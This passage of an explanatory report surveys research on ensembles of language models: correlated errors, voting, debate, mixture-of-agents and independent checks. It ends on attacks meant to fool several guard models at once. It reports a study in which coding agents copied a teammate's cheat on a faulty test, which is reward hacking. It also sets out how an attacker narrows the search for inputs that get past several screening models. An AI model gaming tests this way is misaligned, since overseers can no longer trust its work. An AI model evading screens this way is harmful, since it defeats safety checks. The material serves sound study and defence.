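| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (Chen) | 52 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Competitive programming (Chen) | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

None of these panels is worth even four votes. The forecasting correlation is the highest, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts it with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

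A large panel can be less safe than even these correlations suggest. On the mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2 per cent, but a standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1 per cent. The prediction was probably too low because every model fails on a few of the questions, and pairwise correlations do not show this.

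When two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 13 per cent expected by chance.

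Random choice is a low standard for judging how often wrong models agree, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, and people might agree on those too. The cause of the agreement makes little difference to the outcome of a vote, though. A correct minority can still get the most votes when the wrong models scatter over many answers, but not when they all choose the same one.

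*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answer. On questions with four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

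Chen found direct evidence that the multiple-choice format hides shared failures. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions that no model answered correctly. Most users ask open questions, so multiple-choice benchmarks probably overstate how well the models in an ensemble make up for one another's errors.

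### Similarity among more capable models

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To adjust for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the same probability for two independent models that match the real ones in average probability on the right answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

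Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 80 per cent on questions with four options. Expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks they used, more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for developer and architecture. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore produce a panel of accurate models with unusually similar errors.

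In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models' responses to requests with no right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, and some models from different companies produced the same phrases in a product description.

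Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Of the pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still exceeded the 0.8 threshold for high similarity. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether models are unusually alike, because nobody had collected human responses for comparison.

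Models that use similar metaphors do not necessarily share factual errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this with 38 models. They measured how the models responded to open-ended prompts, then how often they shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Differences in meaning between the responses did not predict fewer shared errors once they allowed for differences in how the text was built.

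### What makes models differ

Choosing models from different developers is easy for a buyer but helps only a little. In Chen's panel of 15 models, the average error correlation on the mixed questions was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On the hard questions, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined 15 open models from five families, using probes on their hidden states to judge whether each model accepted a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent, even though the correlation again fell.

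Replacing a model with one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's can make shared errors more frequent if the new model is less accurate. By the formula for shared errors, two models with 20 per cent error rates and an error correlation of 0.36 are both wrong 9.8 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with a model that has a correlation of 0.26 but a 30 per cent error rate raises the figure to 10.8 per cent.

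Models from different developers may also have a common origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, may cause some of this overlap. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) suggests it as one reason why several Chinese models stayed close to the consensus of a 12-model panel on questions of opinion. The blog does not test this explanation, and five of the 12 models were Chinese, so they helped to set the consensus. An experimenter could measure the effect by training otherwise identical models with and without another model's outputs and comparing their errors.

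Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, slightly more than sharing a developer did. But they labelled each model's architecture by the software class that runs it, and models with the same label often have related training histories. The figure may therefore partly reflect shared data or weights.

Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models with different designs. One was a transformer, as most language models are. Each token in a transformer can draw directly on earlier ones. The other was a Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running summary. The table shows their CAPA scores with each other and with Llama and Mistral, two transformers of similar accuracy from other companies.

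| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made every pair more alike, perhaps because developers use similar examples. But the Mamba model was less similar to Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer was, so architecture may have some effect. The team matched the models by accuracy but not by training data, so the comparison does not isolate architecture.

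*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) found a similar pattern in the internal representations of five small models. The four transformers matched one another more closely than they matched the Mamba model, though the match with Mamba was still far better than chance. The study did not test whether less similar representations lead to different errors.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) provides a much cleaner test, using 82 image classifiers and limiting its main comparisons to models of similar accuracy. Models with different architectures but the same dataset and general training method made more varied errors than copies of one architecture with different random starting weights or training settings. Changing the training objective made errors more varied still, and changing the dataset had the largest effect.

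Combining a standard classifier that was 76.5 per cent accurate with a very differently trained one that was 75.5 per cent accurate raised accuracy to 83.4 per cent. If language models behave the same way, companies that train similar architectures on much the same web text should expect correlated errors. None of the language-model studies above controls architecture and training as well as the classifier experiment did, so how much a new architecture alone would help is uncertain.

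Since labels are unreliable, Tieman and Markou measured differences in the models' text directly. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then adjusted for similarities due only to length and the mix of characters. Pairs of models whose responses shared less structure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning.

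They also used the measure to choose groups of five models. When at least three models had to agree before the group answered, the chosen groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy, and slightly more right ones. This is a useful gain for a method that needs no labelled answers or access to the models' weights, but most errors remain.

### Diversity inside one model

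*Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (Chakrabarti and Balachundhar, 2025) applies similar mathematics to a single model that processes each question in P parallel streams. The theory treats each stream's internal state as the ideal state plus a random error, then averages the streams. It counts an output as a hallucination if it is further than a tolerance δ from the ideal output.

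If σ² is the variance of one stream's error and ρ the average correlation between streams, averaging multiplies the variance by V = (1 − ρ)/P + ρ. A standard inequality then gives

P(hallucination) ≤ V / (V + δ²/σ²).

If δ is twice σ, the bound is 20 per cent for one stream and about 9 per cent for four streams with a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, adding more streams cannot bring the bound below 4.8 per cent.

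Adding streams can eventually do harm if it makes them more alike. If the correlation starts at zero and rises by 0.05 with each extra stream, the bound falls to 8.3 per cent with four streams but rises to 9.7 per cent with eight. The paper proves that the bound has this U shape when correlation grows steadily with the number of streams. In its experiments, the best number of streams varied by task.

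The method requires training, so an operator cannot add it to a finished model. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar gave each stream a small set of extra weights and trained these with a penalty for streams that resembled one another. They used a model with only half a billion parameters.

Scores on hallucination benchmarks improved by a relative 14.6 per cent on average and 25.6 per cent at most. The largest gain, from about 0.40 to 0.50, was on a test that asks whether a summary contains a hallucination, so random guessing would do about as well as the improved model. On three of four tests of factual knowledge, a single stream did best, and the gain on the fourth was only 0.8 per cent. This contrast fits the theory, since averaging can reduce random errors but cannot supply a fact that no stream contains.

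### When a mixed panel helps

The models in a panel with equal votes need to be similarly accurate. Suppose one model is right 95 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent, with independent errors. The majority vote is right only 88.9 per cent of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one.

Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was less accurate than the best member by 10 percentage points on the hard questions and 2 points on the mixed ones.

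When the models are about equally good, lower error correlation seems to help. Chen compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from several models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples from the same model and 0.42 between different models. With three answers per group, the mixed-model group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The advantage on mathematics problems was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

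The panel also needs a voting rule that can use disagreement between its models. If errors are independent and each model's accuracy p is known, the best rule weights each vote by log(p / (1 − p)). In the example above, the strong model gets a weight of 2.94 and each weak one 0.85, so the strong model always decides the answer. The panel is then right 95 per cent of the time, the same as the strong model alone.

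*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models make independent errors, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, however, a weaker model from another family can be a better addition than a stronger one that repeats the panel's mistakes.

A simple vote also ignores how confident each model is, which can be useful information. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined classifiers so that a more confident model could overrule a less confident one. They started with a model that was 82.9 per cent accurate and, by adding only models that were at most 77.4 per cent accurate, raised the combined accuracy to as much as 86.7 per cent. This worked because, when classifiers had been trained differently, each tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right. A language model that states falsehoods confidently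 would be less useful in such a system.

Weighting the models' votes cannot fully make up for shared errors. Kohli tried accuracy-weighted voting and another established method. Even with weights set using the correct answers, these recovered at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Chen tried four ways of choosing the best model for each question, and none reliably beat always using the best single model. One of them, which asked GPT-5-mini to choose, sent every question to that model.

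A panel of models can use disagreement to decide when to abstain. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent models that are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent after an 8–6 split. An operator could accept answers backed by large majorities and send close votes to a person.

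Correlated errors make even unanimous votes less trustworthy. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9 per cent of the items on which they all agreed, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent if their votes were independent. The operator therefore has to set the voting threshold from measured results on similar questions. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the best threshold depends on how errors are correlated and on the relative harm of accepting something bad and rejecting something good. A panel that screens dangerous actions might block an action if even one model objects, while a panel that answers trivia could reasonably accept the majority answer.

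## Can several models catch each other's false statements?

A majority vote is easy to count when every model chooses from the same list of options. Answers to open questions are harder to compare, because models may word the same fact differently or include one false statement in a page of correct text. Researchers have designed procedures for comparing such answers and deciding what to do when they disagree.

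When a system finds a doubtful answer, it can correct it, flag it for review or withhold it. Correcting and withholding both make the remaining answers more accurate, so an accuracy figure alone does not show which one happened. Suppose a system extracts 100 records from documents and gets 80 right. A check then withholds 25 records, of which 15 are wrong and 10 are right. Of the 75 that remain, 70 are right, so accuracy has risen from 80 to 93 per cent. But the check corrected no records, and the user has ten fewer correct ones.

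In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported much the same pattern in a benchmark of six checking layers. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. The article therefore recommends tracking yield, the number of usable records a system delivers, as well as accuracy.

### Asking one model several times

The simplest procedure is self-consistency, a self-ensemble in which the model writes out its reasoning on each attempt and the vote counts only the final answers. The answers vary because the model picks its words with some randomness. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points for the original version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method suits arithmetic because correct attempts all reach the same number, while mistakes tend to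 produce many different ones.

Voting can do worse on facts. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, but she had already shared the physics prize in 1903, so a model could confuse the two years. If we ask a model ten times when she won the chemistry prize, and it answers 1903 eight times and 1911 twice, the vote returns 1903, which is wrong.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, uses the same samples to flag doubtful answers instead of choosing one. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, whatever their wording. In the simplest version, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is

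H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. The Curie answers give −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50, so a system that flags only questions with an entropy above 1 would miss the wrong year. The method is good at catching invented details that change between attempts, but not mistakes the model repeats.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common such repeated mistakes are. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, sampling 50 answers to each question. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. An answer counts as wrong if most samples chose a wrong option.

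| Model | Wrong on all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, chain-of-thought | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Agreement was a useful sign of accuracy for the mini model but almost useless for gpt-4.1. That model gave the most consistent answers, yet its error rate was only four percentage points lower when agreement was strong. Some of the agreement was unrelated to the science. When Ding shuffled the options, part of the models' apparent confidence turned out to come from a bias towards certain positions in the list.

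Agreement can still help an operator decide where to use more computation. Chen sampled GPT-5-nano five times on each question and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers differed. On questions not used to set the threshold, this was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than passing on random questions at the same cost. Flagging leads to correction here because a stronger model can answer the flagged questions. The questions were fairly easy, and Ding found no such benefit on harder ones, where always using gpt-4.1-mini worked better than switching between models.

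### Asking a second model

*SAC3* (2023) adds two checks to catch mistakes that a model repeats. It asks the question again in different words, and it puts the question to a second model. For the Curie question, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Model A answers 1903.
2. The system rewords the question, for example by asking in which year Curie's chemistry Nobel was awarded. Model A again answers 1903.
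3. Model B answers 1911 to both versions.
4. The system compares the answers, finds that the models disagree and flags the original answer.

The system still cannot determine which year is right. It could withhold the answer or send it to someone who can look it up, but replacing 1903 with 1911 is justified only if model B is known to be more reliable on such questions.

Comparing two models' answers catches more false statements when the models share fewer errors. Suppose each model is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, flagging every disagreement catches 64 per cent of one model's errors but also flags 10 per cent of its correct answers. About 91 per cent of the answers on which the models agree are right, compared with 80 per cent for either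 model alone, but one in 11 is still false.

*SAC3* found that the two extra checks caught falsehoods that self-consistency missed. It also found that models differed in what they hallucinated, so the best second model depends on the task.

### Choosing the most typical answer

Long answers rarely match exactly, so a system can instead look for the one most similar to all the others. This approach is called minimum Bayes risk. Fang and colleagues, who work at Meta, built a version named HUMBR:

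1. Several models each write several answers.
2. Software scores the similarity of every pair. In the benchmark tests, closeness in meaning counted for 60 per cent of the score and shared wording for 40 per cent.
3. The answer with the highest average similarity wins.
4. If even that average falls below a threshold, the system abstains.

The idea is that true answers resemble one another more than false ones do. The team tested this on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, and on legal tasks from LegalBench. Each pool held eight answers, four from Llama-3.3-70B and four from Gemini-2.0-Flash.

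| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | LegalBench, contract clauses classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| A language model picks the most consistent answer | 76.5% | 39.2% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 54.2% |
| Best answer in the pool, chosen with the answer key | 81.5% | 69.7% |

The team switched off abstention for these tests, so HUMBR's gains came from choosing better answers, not from withholding bad ones. The last row shows that none of the eight answers was right on 30 per cent of the contract questions, so no method of selection could have helped there. The team did not compare its pool with eight answers from a single model, so the results do not show whether mixing models helped.

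HUMBR also suits long texts better than short facts. The false sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" shares nine of its ten words with the correct version, which ends in 1911, so the two get a wording score of 0.9 even though they contradict each other. The correct version scores only about 0.15 against "It was 1911", which is also correct.

Meta used HUMBR to draft interpretations of regulations, with 16 answers from four models and a strict threshold for abstention. In a blind comparison, legal experts preferred HUMBR's drafts 30 times and human lawyers' drafts seven times. The experts read passages in isolation, which favoured HUMBR, because lawyers usually define a term once for a whole document and so their passages seemed to leave things out. HUMBR's drafts contradicted the source less often than the lawyers' (2.5 against 4.7 per cent) but contained uncited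 references twice as often (25.2 against 12.4 per cent). Fang and colleagues say that many of these were numbers the source implied but did not state, and concede that they technically count as hallucinations.

### Letting the models talk

In a debate, models can give reasons as well as answers:

1. Each model answers the question alone.
2. Each model reads the others' answers and explanations, then revises its own.
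3. The models repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. The system takes a vote on the final answers.

Suppose models A and C answer that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1903, while model B answers 1911. A vote would return 1903. In the first round of debate, model B responds that the 1903 prize was for physics and that she shared it with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. If this evidence leads A and C to switch to 1911, the debate has corrected the error. But model B also receives the two opposing answers and might switch to 1903, in which case the system would report the wrong year with all three models in agreement.

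ReConcile, a "round-table" method from 2023, uses different models and weights their votes by how confident they are. The weighting helps only if more confident answers are more likely to be right, but gpt-4.1's agreement with itself was barely related to whether it was right.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether debate adds anything to voting. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and compared several forms of debate with a vote on the copies' first answers.

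| Model | One answer | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate lost to voting on average, even though it used 15 model calls to voting's five because each of the five copies answered once and revised twice. However, most of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, which included medical questions and common sense, two rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others' answers beat voting by about 1.3 percentage points for Qwen and lost by about 1.4 points for Llama. The results for factual questions are therefore less one-sided than the averages.

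Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. They represent a model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A model with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Suppose it then reads five answers from models with the same beliefs and adds them to its counts. On average, three of the five are right, so the expected new probability is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), still 3/5. Individual debates may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

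The theory assumes that models count answers without judging the arguments behind them. Debate can do better if a model can recognize a good explanation that it would not have produced itself, as A and C did in the Curie example. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version in which any model that reached the right answer kept it. This raised Qwen's average to between 82 and 84 per cent, but it requires knowing the right answer. When they nudged the models towards the majority's answer instead, debate improved to about 76 per cent, still slightly below a simple vote.

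A fairer comparison gives debate and voting the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) did this with 23 small models, comparing debates among three agents over three rounds with votes among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three benchmarks that left room for improvement. That advantage disappeared when debate was compared with voting, which scored 2.3 points higher on common-sense questions.

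### Quality against diversity

Most of these debates used copies of one model, so each copy could add little that the others lacked. Teams of different models might do better, and *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found some support for this. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical models.

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested where such gains come from by replacing one of three copies of a model in a debate with a different model. On mathematics problems, the remaining copies gained an average of 9.58 percentage points in accuracy after one exchange when the replacement was the more accurate model, and 0.49 points when it was not. Both figures exclude the improvement from copies debating among themselves.

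In the clearest test, two members of the ensemble were always copies of Qwen-7B and the third varied. "Uptake" is the share of cases in which a Qwen-7B copy with a wrong answer corrected it after reading a right answer from the third member.

| Third member | Initial accuracy | Uptake | Gain after one exchange | Gain after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen-7B | 58.7% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.8% | 62.2% | 7.9 points | 11.1 points |
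| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2% | 60.4% | 16.9 points | 21.4 points |

The gain roughly doubled with the stronger new model, but uptake hardly changed. Nilayam and colleagues found that the gain was roughly proportional to uptake multiplied by the new model's lead in accuracy.

Adding a weaker model also changed answers, both for better and for worse. On questions that required combining several facts, Gemma-3-12B adopted Qwen-7B's correct answers 62.5 per cent of the time. Adding Qwen-7B raised the share of wrong answers that became right by 9.67 percentage points, and the share of right answers that became wrong by 9.25 points. The net gain was 1.17 points.

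This suggests that mixed debate mostly passes answers from a strong model to weaker ones. In the five settings where the researchers could check, the panel's majority never did better than the influential member's best result. An operator who already knows which model is strongest could ask only that model and avoid paying for 15 responses.

The same dispute arose earlier over mixture-of-agents, in which several models propose answers and another model, the aggregator, combines them into a new one. Unlike a vote, this can in principle produce a correct answer that no proposer gave, but the aggregator may also introduce new errors by merging details that do not belong together. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that six open models, working in three layers, scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 51.3 per cent for one of the six, WizardLM,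 alone. That benchmark measures how often a GPT-4-based judge prefers a response, not whether the response is true.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, then replaced the six models with six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of them. With the same aggregator, two layers and six proposals in each case, the repeated samples scored 65.7 per cent and the mix 59.1 per cent. The number of answers therefore does not explain the gap, but the other five models were much weaker than WizardLM, scoring between 25.4 and 43.9 per cent on their own.

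Li and colleagues also compared 13 mixes of models with repeated samples from a single model on general knowledge, code and mathematics. Repeated samples scored higher in all three subjects when the researchers chose the best model for each, which requires knowing in advance which model that is. When they pooled the subjects and used the same single model throughout, two of the mixes scored higher, but by less than half a percentage point.

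Diversity did help when quality stayed the same. In the team's analysis of general knowledge questions, a one-standard-deviation increase in the proposers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the same increase in diversity. On code, the gains were 4.5 and 1.4. In another test, the team combined 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. The score rose by about two points when the second model was similarly accurate, and fell by more than 1.5 when it was weaker.

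Chen's tests on newer models fit this account, since mixing helped only when the models were similarly accurate. The advantage over repeated samples of the best model ranged from one to five points across all 60 ways that Chen split the samples.

Diversity therefore seems worthwhile mainly when several models are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is best for a given question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* surveyed tests of methods that build on an unchanged model and found a great variety of benchmarks and models, which makes it difficult to compare studies more precisely. Few of the studies here measured false statements directly. Most measured accuracy on questions that every model had to answer, so they cannot show whether a panel would have abstained at the right times.

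### How discussion destroys independence

Once models read one another's answers, their mistakes are no longer independent, so a unanimous final vote may be an error that one model made and the others adopted.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measured how far models in a debate conform to the most common answer. Conformity was 73.4 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 95.4 per cent for one with 32 billion. The larger model reached 58.6 per cent accuracy through debate but 63.0 per cent when each copy reviewed its own answer alone, and debate used 3.1 times as many tokens. The test used 100 difficult arithmetic problems, run three times, so it is weak evidence that larger models conform more in general.

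Discussion can also fail even when one member has the fact that matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described tests in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents held pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of other Claude models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence, but in groups they failed to share it or act on it.

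These results matter for rare facts, which perhaps only one model in a panel has learned. The panel benefits from that model only if it states the fact and the others revise their answers.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers related evidence about how agents influence one another. Agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit the correct code anyway or report the test, but the rules forbade them to write code that merely exploited it. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work.

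Rejecting a cheat did not remove its influence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one honest agent's warning and two after a second warning. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

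Cheating differs from hallucination. Vaid's agents had been told the rule and had something to gain by breaking it, since the copied method passed the test, whereas a model that repeats a false date gains nothing and may have no way of knowing that the date is false. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks. Still, the results raise the question of whether some models in a fact-checking system would repeat a rejected answer if they could still read it, even though it was labelled as rejected. An experimenter could test this by planting false facts instead of cheats and comparing panels that see a rejected claim with panels that don't.

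The obvious precaution is to record every model's answer before any discussion begins. An operator can then see whether a unanimous verdict among five models began with all five agreeing or with one answer that the others adopted.

### What another opinion cannot supply

Even models that never communicate can agree on something false, and a panel cannot distinguish a shared misconception from real knowledge. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) asked several models separately for trading signals and found that they still tended to agree. Ding found that, of three Claude models, the two smaller ones shared wrong answers with the gpt-4.1 models more often than chance would predict.

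Like a single model, a panel that uses no outside sources can recall only what is stored in its weights, though it can draw on the weights of all its members. If none of them learned a particular person's birthday, voting or debate will produce it only by luck.

A search tool can overcome this limit. For the Curie question, a page from the Nobel Foundation would give the correct year even if every model had answered 1903. The system could then correct the answer instead of only flagging it. But a model still has to choose a page and interpret it correctly, and an attacker may have written that page.

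Other checks do not depend on a model's judgement. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules, so it rejects an invalid step even if several models make the same mistake. It does not check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant to ask. For ordinary business data, a much simpler test may be enough. Microsoft (2026) describes a system in which ordinary software, rather than a language model, copies certain fields, such as the severity of an incident, straight from the source record, so no model can hallucinate them. A test then confirms that each copied value equals the original.

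In the earlier example, model A was right 80 per cent of the time, and about 91 per cent of the answers that a second model agreed with were right. If a mechanical check passed every correct answer and rejected 95 per cent of the wrong ones, 98.8 per cent of the answers that passed would be right. Such a check does better because its failures are largely unrelated to the reasons models make mistakes.

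In InfoQ's benchmark, fixed checks of this kind beat paid models. The article recommends replacing generated text with direct lookups where possible, and fixing the initial extraction before adding more checks, because a check cannot supply a record that the system failed to extract. But many claims cannot be tested with a fixed check. No simple rule can decide whether a summary is fair to its source or whether a medical explanation leaves out something important, so a model or a person still has to judge those.

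## Can an attacker fool several models at once?

A panel of models reduces hallucination to the extent that its members make different mistakes on the questions ordinary users ask. An attacker chooses the question, so even a rare shared mistake may be enough to fool the whole panel.

Suppose someone can word a forbidden request in a million ways, and each of two guards (models that screen messages for attacks) misses 1,000 of them. If the misses are independent, we would expect about one wording to get past both. A wording picked at random would have only a one-in-a-million chance, but the attacker has to find that wording only once, and can shorten the search by collecting the 1,000 wordings that beat the first guard and trying only those on the second.

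An ensemble fails on inputs where the weaknesses of enough of its members overlap. If any guard can block a message, an attack must fool every guard. If three guards take a majority vote, it must fool at least two. A smaller overlap makes the attacker's search longer, but it stops the attack only if no search the attacker can run would find a working input.

Researchers estimate the overlap between the inputs that fool two models by measuring transfer, the share of successful attacks on model A that also work on model B. High transfer shows that the overlap is large, but low transfer is harder to interpret, because an attacker who targeted only A was not looking for inputs that also fool B.

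### Ensembles of image classifiers

Low transfer can be misleading, as an early experiment shows. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately to spot altered pictures. One examined the picture, another the classifier's inner layers and the third its final hidden layer. The table shows how often attacks on one detector also fooled the others.

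| Attack built against | Fooled picture detector | Fooled inner-layer detector | Fooled final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The team attacked a system that combined all three detectors and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. The size of the change needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for a person to see.

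The same team tested a defence that compared a classifier's answers for a picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. Compared with fooling the colour reduction alone, fooling the whole system took a 23 per cent larger change on handwritten digits but a smaller change on colour photographs.

Later defences tried to make the ensemble's members differ. One method trained several networks together and rewarded them for spreading their remaining probability over different wrong answers. A second trained each network to sort the classes into two groups in a different way, so that their combined outputs formed a code that could tolerate some errors. A third combined networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision.

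Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all three methods in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The NIST taxonomy describes the 13 defences this team circumvented. For the first method, the original paper had reported 48.4 per cent accuracy under attack, but that figure mostly reflected weak attacks, which used only ten steps. Larger steps reduced accuracy to 26 per cent, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10 per cent. Repeating the attack from other starting points reduced it to 7 per cent, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

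In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed an ensemble inside a single network. It works as follows:

1. The system makes copies of the picture at several resolutions and adds random noise to them.
2. The network processes the copies together, and small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the possible labels.
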